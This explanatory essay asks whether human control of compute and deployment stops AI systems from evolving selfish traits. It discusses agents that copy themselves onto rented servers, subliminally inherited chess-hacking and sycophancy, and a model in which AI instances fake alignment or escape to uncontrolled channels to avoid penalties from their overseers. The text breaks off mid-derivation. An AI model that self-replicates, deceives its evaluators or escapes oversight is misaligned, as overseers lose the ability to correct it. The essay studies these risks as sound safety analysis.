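# Human control of compute and deployment as a check on AI reproduction

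## Why might human control of computing stop AI systems from evolving on their own?

Natural selection makes a trait more common in a population when individuals with the trait leave more descendants than those without it. Some researchers expect it to act on artificial intelligence too. If AI systems with certain traits spread faster than others, those traits will come to dominate, even if nobody asked for them. A common reply is that programs need machines and electricity to multiply, and people own and pay for both, so people decide which systems spread.

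A model is the trained core of a system such as ChatGPT. It consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Compute is the processing hardware and running time needed to train or use a model. An agent is a model connected to tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. A gatekeeper is any person or organisation whose consent a system needs before it can spread, such as the developer who holds the weights, the cloud company that rents out machines, or the customer who pays the bill.

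The idea that machines might evolve past their makers is almost as old as Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, traces it to the English novelist Samuel Butler. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and that people would be to them what "the horse and the dog are to man". Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin took up the idea again in a 1991 essay on artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software and other man-made media. Boudry and Friederich criticise many of the early forecasts for treating evolution as progress towards perfection, with machines as the obvious next step. Natural selection has no such direction, so a serious version of the argument has to start by defining it.

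### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory of evolution by natural selection to three principles: individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (inheritance). When all three hold, the population will change. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

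A made-up case shows how easily AI systems could meet the conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. A company starts with 1,000 running copies each of two chatbots, A and B. They vary in that A spends a customer's money as soon as a request seems to call for it, while B asks for confirmation first. New copies of each chatbot inherit its behaviour because they run from the same weights. The two also reproduce at different rates, because customers find A less bothersome and the company therefore adds 20 per cent to the copies of A each month and 5 per cent to the copies of B. After twelve months, the company runs about 8,900 copies of A and 1,800 of B, and A's share has risen from half to 83 per cent. The company was meeting demand, and nobody there decided that chatbots should spend money without asking.

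Lewontin deliberately kept his three principles general. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so genes, cell contents and culture all qualify, and he gave no reason why reproduction rates must differ. Resources need not be scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will undergo selection if one divides faster. The principles also don't require organisms to copy themselves or selection to be blind, so dogs bred by people can meet the conditions as well as wild wolves can.

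### The argument that AI systems will evolve to be selfish

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the three conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that variation comes from demand, because an army, a retailer and a private user want different agents and will adapt them to their needs. Features can be inherited without exact copying, because developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before, and rivals imitate successful products. Reproduction rates differ because buyers adopt some systems and abandon others.

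Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens the safety measures that people would otherwise insist on. He uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it is intentional. One of his biological examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. This behaviour evolved without the fluke intending it, because flukes that had this effect on ants left more offspring.

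Two of his cases show how the same could happen with software. In the first, an agent told only not to get caught breaking the law has more options than an agent told not to break it. Those extra options sometimes help, so firms that use the looser rule gain on firms that do not. In the second, a company has one system that it can easily switch off and another that it has built deep into its daily operations. The company is much more likely to switch off the first, so systems that are hard to remove accumulate over time without anyone intending it.

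Hendrycks calls his scenario hypothetical and says the strength of the effect depends on how fast AI systems change, how many different ones exist and how hard their owners compete. His evidence that competition already erodes safety is historical. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The deep-learning systems that succeeded such programs perform better but are far harder to understand. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it includes no case of a population of AI systems growing more selfish over generations, so the claim that they would do so rests on the analogy with biology.

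### The objection in four steps

The reply from human control can grant Hendrycks all three of Lewontin's conditions. It denies that they lead where he thinks they do:

1. Every copy of an AI system needs compute, money and a place to run.
2. People grant these things.
3. People therefore decide which systems reproduce.
4. The traits that spread are therefore the traits that the systems' designers want.

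Earlier critics made a stronger claim than the four-step argument needs. Boudry (2025), in a plain-language summary also called *The Selfish Machine*, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who held that AI systems never passed through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. Under the four-step argument, selection may act on AI at full strength, as it does on cattle and wheat, and what matters is who does the selecting.

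The first two steps, that copies need resources and that people grant them, are statements of fact, though the second could stop being true. The last two are inferences, and each goes beyond what the earlier steps establish. The "people" in the third step are developers, cloud companies, customers and governments with different aims, while the fourth step refers only to designers. In the example of the two chatbots, the company approved every copy and still ended up with a trait it had never considered.

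### AI systems as domesticated animals

Boudry and Friederich give the fullest defence of the idea that human selection changes the outcome. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully copies preserve traits and how far success depends on an individual's own features. They consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents direct the process. A population can meet Lewontin's minimum conditions for evolution by natural selection and still evolve very differently from one under the blind selection that produces ruthless animals. They argue that Hendrycks shows that these minimum conditions are met, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

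Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals, and to dogs in particular. Biologists most often call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Dog breeders have favoured meekness and obedience in many breeds, and they kill aggressive animals or keep them from mating. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. AI developers similarly decide which systems to build, approve and release, whereas GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight changes. The two philosophers expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a drive to dominate.

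The comparison supports a weaker claim than the fourth step. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and AI systems that an army selected for lethality would be fully domesticated in this sense. Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Breeders can also select only on traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich concede that modern AI systems are opaque even to the engineers who build them, but reply that people bred plants and animals for ages without knowing about DNA. That is true, but one of their own examples shows the risk of breeding without such knowledge. New potato varieties often turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

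Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. In an appendix, he accepts that people select AI systems but denies that they select freely. A firm picks the system that keeps it competitive, which may differ from the one it would pick if it had no rivals. On this view, the person who chooses the system carries out the market's selection, and Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

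Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to the safety record of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid unsafe carriers, regulators set standards and courts award damages. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competing operators would cut corners. These cases show that competition can reward safety, but it did so under particular conditions. A plane crash, for example, is public, and the airline pays for it. An AI system that misled its owner without leaving a trace, or that harmed somebody other than its owner, would face no such penalty until someone found out. Boudry and Friederich qualify their own argument in much the same way, saying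 that the outcome depends on consumer preferences for safety, strict regulation and liability law.

Human control might also fail if a system understood what people select against and hid it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a motive to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the trait came from. They add that for the process to be Darwinian, the concealment would have to last through many generations, each a little more selfish than the one before, without designers effectively correcting it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. Their reply is fair against an evolutionary account of how selfishness begins, but it does not address deceptive systems that arise in some other way, which they say they leave aside.

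Boudry and Friederich conclude that selection under intelligent planning need not favour selfishness, even in a harsh market, so long as people keep control of reproduction. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, with some source of variation, and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to acquire the drives that Hendrycks fears, with grave danger for human societies. Even then, blind selection would not be certain, because sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own evolution. Hendrycks and his critics both think that uncontrolled reproduction would be dangerous, but they disagree about how much control people have while copies still need human approval.

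### Selection for usefulness

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen agrees with Boudry and Friederich but gives a different reason. He argues that living things must constantly rebuild themselves or die, and that natural selection has given them drives that serve this end, such as thirst, fear and the desire for rank. A language model does not rebuild itself. It produces answers for other people, according to goals that other people set. Staff and equipment at the data centre keep the power on, and if the supply failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. The selective pressure on AI comes from users, who keep the technologies that satisfy them, so AI spreads because it is useful. Heylighen concludes that this pressure makes AI submissive rather than dominant.

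Heylighen acknowledges that when people select systems for pleasing their users, the systems become sycophantic and confirm what users already believe. He links this to cases in which chatbots encouraged people further into paranoia, psychosis or suicide. Hendrycks lists nearly the same trait among the features that help a system spread, describing systems that only appear useful and tell users what they want to hear. By his definition, this behaviour is selfish whenever it spreads a system while harming the user. The two writers expect similar behaviour but give it opposite names. The difference hardly matters for the four-step objection, because selection by satisfied customers can favour this harmful trait even when people approve every copy.

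Heylighen's argument is theoretical, and it applies better to a chatbot that waits for a prompt than to an agent with a budget and standing orders to keep a business going. Such an agent would have no inborn urge to survive, but staying in operation would be part of its task. Whether that aim came from an inner drive or an instruction would make little difference to how long the agent lasted.

### Reproduction with outside help

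Biology has many examples of things that evolve even though they cannot reproduce without help, so the first two steps do not by themselves show that an AI system cannot evolve.

Viruses are the clearest example of reproduction that depends on outside machinery. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discusses retroviruses, the group that includes HIV. A retrovirus causes the cell it infects to copy the viral sequence into the cell's own DNA. The cell later uses that sequence to make the RNA and protein coat of new viruses. Except through accidental recycling, no part of the old virus ends up in the new one. Retroviruses still evolve, often to our detriment. Godfrey-Smith calls this scaffolded reproduction, in which something has parents and offspring but machinery outside it makes them.

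Whether AI systems can evolve does not depend on whether copying them counts as reproduction, because Lewontin's conditions require only a correlation between parent and offspring, however it arises. James Griesemer (2013), in *Scaffolded Development*, defends a narrower account of reproduction that relies on material overlap, meaning that offspring consist partly of matter that once belonged to the parent, and addresses Godfrey-Smith's challenge from viruses. Copying a model's weights to a new machine transfers no matter, so the copy would not count as offspring if overlap were strictly required. Under Godfrey-Smith's account, it could.

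An experiment that Lewontin describes is closer to AI's situation, because people supplied everything the RNA needed to reproduce. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the four building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Occasional copying errors produced mutants. With a chemical that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute. Over an hour of steady growth with the chemical, the ratio of mutant to original would grow roughly forty thousandfold.

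The RNA could not copy itself without the enzyme, so whoever held the enzyme could have ended the process at any moment by withholding it. But while the enzyme was there, the resistant mutant could take over without anyone selecting it or knowing it existed. The supplier of a scaffold can always stop reproduction altogether. To steer reproduction, the supplier must also be able to tell the variants apart, and must provide the scaffold to some and withhold it from others.

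Dependence is not always permanent, either. In *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat studies how collections of organisms become individuals in their own right. In the model he builds on, a structure imposed from outside acts as a scaffold. "Endogenization" is the later change by which the population comes to produce for itself what the scaffold used to provide. Bourrat's subject is the history of life, and the model does not estimate whether software could make a similar change. But it does mean that needing a scaffold today is weak evidence of needing one indefinitely.

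### Where the four steps can fail

Even a stolen copy of an AI system runs on hardware that somebody built and powers, so the first step of the objection, unlike the other three, holds in every failure its critics have in mind.

| How control could fail | Step that gives way | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-funding agents | People grant the resources | An agent's own income pays for its compute |
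| Unauthorised copying | People grant the resources | A system takes compute that nobody offered it |
| Automated infrastructure | People grant the resources | Software approves new machines and no person looks at the request |
| Published weights | People decide which systems reproduce | Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and its developer cannot recall it |
| Divided gatekeepers | People decide which systems reproduce | One lenient company or country undoes the refusal of all the others |
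| Human patrons | The traits that spread are those designers want | Users fund and defend a system because of how it behaves toward them |
| Approval of whole systems | The traits that spread are those designers want | Gatekeepers accept a system for one trait and multiply its other traits along with it |

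## What counts as reproduction for an AI system, and who decides?

An AI system can multiply in several ways, and each needs the consent of different people, but the objection from human control rests on treating reproduction as one thing that people either allow or refuse. People can start another copy, which is a running instance of the same weights, or train existing weights further to produce a fine-tuned variant. They can also train a successor, a new model that inherits from earlier ones through data, code, methods or its developer's choices. A model and its copies, variants and successors form a lineage. Some agents differ from each other only in a few short text files, so they can multiply without anyone copying or training a model.

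### Copies, variants and successors

A running copy needs the weights and hardware that can hold them. A model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 13.5 gigabytes when each parameter occupies 4 bits. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that file in under two minutes. Running the copy costs more than transferring it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents running the company's Claude models spent 800 cumulative hours on a research problem and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, one agent running nonstop for 30 days would cost about $16,200. An agent that only reads and writes text would probably cost less, since these agents were also running experiments.

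Copies of the same weights inherit the same behaviour, though their owners can give them different instructions and tools. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights to itself, so every authorised copy runs on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners operate. Anyone may download open weights, and a person with suitable hardware can run a copy without anyone else's permission.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A common method that needs little compute is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, the variant uses W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin trained tables, r (the rank) is their shorter dimension, and α scales the change. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

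By a rough calculation, fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) costs less than $4 in chip rental. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the run requires about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $3 an hour finishes in a little over an hour. Preparing the data and repeating failed runs would add to the cost. The publisher of open weights cannot refuse such a job, whereas the developer of a closed model can, because customers have to fine-tune through its own service.

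Successors at the frontier cost far more. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Forbes figures cited in Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, though training new models was only part of that. Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview five months later, in April 2026, although work on Mythos Preview may have begun well before Opus 4.5 appeared. A project of this size needs the approval of the developer's leadership, as well as investors and suppliers of chips and data centres.

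### Agents defined by text files

OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, turns a language model into a long-running agent. Everyone runs the same program, and a set of text files distinguishes one agent from another. These files total about 50 kilobytes and hold the agent's personality, instructions and memories. A 13.5-gigabyte model is about 270,000 times as large and would take three hours to upload over a 10-megabit-per-second home connection, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the text files.

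Such an agent can multiply in a few ordinary steps. If its owner has given it the password to a cloud account, it can rent a virtual server, download OpenClaw from the public repository, copy its text files to the server and start the program. Two agents with the same personality and much the same aims are then running. The owner may have asked for this, but none of the steps technically requires a person.

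The text files cannot do anything by themselves. At every step the program sends text to a language model and acts on the reply, so the new agent needs access to a model. This is usually a paid service whose provider can block the account. But the files also work with other models, so a blocked agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model on hardware it can reach. Like a retrovirus, the agent depends on outside machinery, but it can choose among several hosts.

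Text-defined agents also vary more freely than copies of a model. An agent adds to its memory files as it works, and its offspring inherit those additions. Anyone can edit the files or combine those of two agents. Moving an agent to a different model can also change its behaviour, even if the text stays the same.

| Form | What the new system inherits | What can vary | Time and money | Whose consent it needs |
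|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | The same weights | Instructions, tools and settings | Under two minutes to send 13.5 GB at 1 gigabit per second; $22.50 per agent-hour in Anthropic's research project | Whoever holds the weights and whoever supplies the machine |
| Fine-tuned variant | Existing weights, with changes or an added adapter | Any behaviour that further training can alter | About an hour and under $4 for a small job on a 27-billion-parameter model (estimate) | The developer if the weights are closed; otherwise only the supplier of the machine |
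| Successor model | Data, code, methods and design choices, sometimes weights | Potentially everything | Five months between Anthropic's best models of November 2025 and April 2026; part of about $17 billion in half-yearly costs | The developer's leadership, its investors and its suppliers |
| Text-defined agent | About 50 KB of text | Personality, instructions, memories and the model behind them | A fraction of a second to copy, then the price of a server and a model | A host and a model provider, or only the machine's owner if the model is open |

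### How successors inherit

Successors also inherit through distillation, a more direct route than the reuse of data and designs that Hendrycks pointed to. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student may train on text the teacher has written, or it may learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Matching probabilities gives the student more information, because text records only the token the teacher picked, while the probabilities also show how likely the other tokens were.

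A common measure of the mismatch between teacher and student is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)], where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and training reduces it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that developers commonly train smaller models from larger ones this way and increasingly use a version in which the teacher grades text the student wrote.

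Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows that the company already trains new models on data made by earlier ones. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company increasingly uses Claude to generate and process training data, run experiments and automate safety audits. Anthropic describes a feedback loop in which each version helps develop the next. A successor can therefore inherit from Claude even if its training starts from random weights.

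### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then train a student model, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining answers without showing it the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat". Cloud's team reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model from Alibaba Cloud's Qwen family.

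The effect arises partly because a biased teacher picks some numbers slightly more often than an unbiased one. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing every number in the teacher's sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only the overall frequencies. In small models from the Pythia family, these artificial lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. In OLMo, another family, they passed on only 5 to 36 per cent, so frequencies cannot explain the whole effect. The starting weights also matter. Cloud's team showed that when teacher and student begin from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs can also move it toward the teacher on other subjects.

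Later experiments tested more than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer unrelated everyday instructions, and removed any text about counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining 11,000 answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 per cent. When the team restricted training to the layers that relate words to one another, the student reached 59.8 per cent, while its teacher scored 95.2 per cent.

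The same team altered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model so that it always tried to hack a chess program it could not beat fairly, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Student models trained on 100,000 of its number sequences tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the unaltered model. Students of teachers without this tendency did so in at most 7.3 per cent. Another teacher learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did this for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French.

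In the chess and French experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which carry more information than the numbers alone. One arbitrary mathematical skill transferred only through probabilities, not through sampled text. The students were always weaker than their teachers. Dubiński and colleagues present the results as proof that such transfer can happen, but leave open how often it does.

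Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable way to pass traits between models. In their tests, it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter, and it often depended on the exact wording of the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training. Without that prompt, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent, close to the original model's 8.9 per cent.

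Adapters make subliminal learning much stronger, but the claim that they cause it has not held up. Avoiding them does not rule it out, especially for a developer with a lot of generated data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison, tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every adapter rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference when the researchers supplied far more unique data. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

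A more important limit for successors is that teacher and student need to be alike. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. They counted a run as successful when the student was more likely to name the target animal than every control student was. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of runs succeeded, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14 per cent succeeded, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

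The strongest evidence therefore concerns fine-tuned variants and successors built on the same base model. A successor trained from fresh weights should inherit less from its predecessor through meaningless numbers, though ordinary text can still carry a preference between model families. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which filtered answers to everyday questions carried such a preference. Other researchers attribute that result to faint traces of the preference in the wording, which human readers and AI judges could often find when they looked for them.

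### How much of AI development does AI do?

Successors also inherit from earlier models that help build them. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts lines of code, which Anthropic warns measure quantity rather than quality, and the company's method of tracing lines to Claude has gaps. Anthropic's later stock-market filing puts Claude's share of code contributions at more than 90 per cent for September 2026. Infobae points out that the filing does not define "contribution" and that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics. The rise from 80 to 90 per cent may partly reflect a change in what Anthropic counted.

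Writing code is only part of building a model, so Anthropic created an index of all its research and development work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude did at least large pieces of it under close direction. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

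Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks. The label "leads" can also suggest more independence than Claude has. In the $18,000 research project, Claude agents designed every experiment and closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

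Outside checks remain partial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that share highly uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that they used Claude mainly as an assistant. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

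### Which forms have a central gate?

Central control is clearest for frontier successors. Few companies can afford to train one, each project takes months, and a small group of executives can stop it. As Claude does more of the work, it becomes harder for those executives to know everything a successor has inherited, but they still decide whether to train and release it. A developer also controls authorised copies and variants of a closed model as long as it keeps the weights secure.

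Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who copies or modifies them. Hosts and model providers can refuse to serve text-defined agents, but there are many of both, and one provider's refusal does not bind another. These agents can be copied quickly and cheaply, and their offspring inherit changes made to them. Copies of unchanged weights also spread quickly, but they introduce no new inherited traits.

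For this reason, a statement that is true of successors may be false of running copies. Boudry and Friederich are right that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. But we can't infer from this who can start another copy of a published model, or how many agents with the same text files are running on rented servers. If every frontier developer stopped training successors, people could still copy and fine-tune the open models they had already downloaded.

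## Does choosing which systems are copied mean choosing which traits spread?

Suppose people control every copy of every AI system, so that no system runs until somebody approves it and every refusal holds. The first three steps of the objection from human control are then true. The fourth step, that the traits designers want are the ones that spread, still does not follow, because people approve or refuse whole systems and have usually examined only a few of the traits in the systems they approve.

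Gatekeepers tend to examine what they can easily compare, such as price, test scores and how many users come back. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it advertised better results on demanding tasks at lower cost in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), the model scored 62 on an index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, between Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. It cost $4.00 per task, down from $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. Customers can compare these figures quickly, but finding out how often a model hides its mistakes takes far more work.

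### How unselected traits change

Breeders who select for one trait often change others by accident. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, has a standard equation for this:

R = Gβ

R lists how much each trait's average changes from one generation to the next. β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly. G is a table of how the inherited parts of the traits vary. Its diagonal holds each trait's variance, and the other entries hold the covariances, which measure how much two traits rise and fall together.

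Imagine a company choosing among many versions of an agent. The versions differ in persistence (how long they keep working on a hard task) and in overreach (how readily they act without permission). Both traits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5, so persistent versions also tend to overreach. The company selects for persistence with a strength of 0.4 and ignores overreach:

- Change in persistence: (1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.4
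- Change in overreach: (0.5 × 0.4) + (1 × 0) = 0.2

Since both variances are 1, these changes are in standard deviations. If G stayed the same for five rounds, persistence would rise by 2 standard deviations and overreach by 1, even though nobody at the company wanted more overreach. With a covariance of −0.5, overreach would instead fall by 0.2 each round, so an unselected trait can also improve by luck.

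The company can stop overreach from rising by selecting against it with a strength of 0.2. Overreach then changes by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, but persistence rises by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 instead of 0.4, a quarter less. The company must also measure overreach before it can select against it. A rival that didn't select against overreach would be half a standard deviation ahead in persistence after five rounds.

These numbers are invented, and a real estimate of G would require measurements of both traits across many related models. The equation also assumes that selection acts only on existing variation, but AI developers can train a model both to be persistent and to ask permission, even if that combination was rare or absent among earlier versions. Training can also have side effects, as when Dubiński and colleagues passed on letter-counting ability through answers to unrelated instructions.

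### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI lost control of one of GPT-4o's traits even though it fully controlled the model's copies. The model was closed, and OpenAI decided which version ChatGPT's users received. On 24 and 25 April, it rolled out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

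The selection began in training. OpenAI had taken a pre-trained model, tuned it on examples of ideal responses and then used reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals rates the model's responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

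The release process then selected for much the same thing. OpenAI ran an A/B test that compared the reactions and usage of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

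OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company got a trait it had explicitly rejected. The response equation fits the case loosely, with user approval as the selected trait and flattery as the correlated one. But here flattery helped cause the approval, because people often approve of an answer when it agrees with them. Selecting harder on the same feedback would therefore have made the problem worse.

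Control of the copies did let OpenAI undo the mistake quickly. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also helped that anyone who used ChatGPT could notice the flattery. OpenAI would have learned much more slowly about a trait that appeared only in rare situations, or one that users enjoyed. Some users later campaigned to keep GPT-4o available because they were fond of it.

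Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. By September 2026, its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff used it internally. Every such test lets the gatekeeper select for another trait, but it also favors any system that passes without having the trait.

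### Penalties when evaluators make mistakes

The economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao, both at MIT, worked out when that advantage becomes large enough to defeat human control. Their November 2026 preprint, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describes a population of AI instances, each a fixed amount of compute that can run one copy of a reference model. An instance's offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from about three months to a year.

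An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed instance spends everything on its own replication. People judge instances by their behavior. If they consider an instance self-directed, they limit its deployment, withhold compute or deny it further training. The replication penalty, π, is the fraction of its offspring that an instance loses when people judge it self-directed.

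If the judges never make mistakes, a self-directed instance leaves m(1 − π) offspring and an aligned one leaves m(1 − c), where m is the number a self-directed instance would leave without a penalty. Aligned instances leave more offspring whenever π is larger than c. If behaving well uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, any penalty above 10 per cent is enough. In this simple case, human control works as the four-step objection assumes, and a harsher penalty increases the advantage of aligned instances.

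Lo and Zhao then let the judges misclassify a fraction ε of instances and give the systems two more ways to respond. The display type remains self-directed but takes a penalty, d, to look aligned. The escape type takes a penalty, x, to replicate through channels that people do not control. Each type passes its behaviour on to its offspring, and its growth factor is its number in one cycle divided by its number in the previous cycle.

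| Type | How it responds to control | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Keeps replicating and avoids the penalty only when judges make a mistake | m[1 − (1 − ε)π] |
| Compliant | Pays c to help people but sometimes suffers a mistaken penalty | m(1 − c)(1 − επ) |
| Display | Pays d to look aligned and avoids the penalty | m(1 − d) |
| Escape | Pays x to replicate elsewhere and avoids the penalty | m(1 − x) |

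Selection favours the type with the highest growth factor. For compliance to beat self-direction, (1 − c)(1 − επ) must be greater than 1 − (1 − ε)π. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the penalty:

π > c / (1 − 2ε + cε)

Mistakes raise this bound, because they let some self-directed instances off and punish some compliant ones. Compliance must also beat whichever of display and escape is cheaper, which gives an upper bound:

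π < [min(d, x) − c] / [ε(1 − c)]

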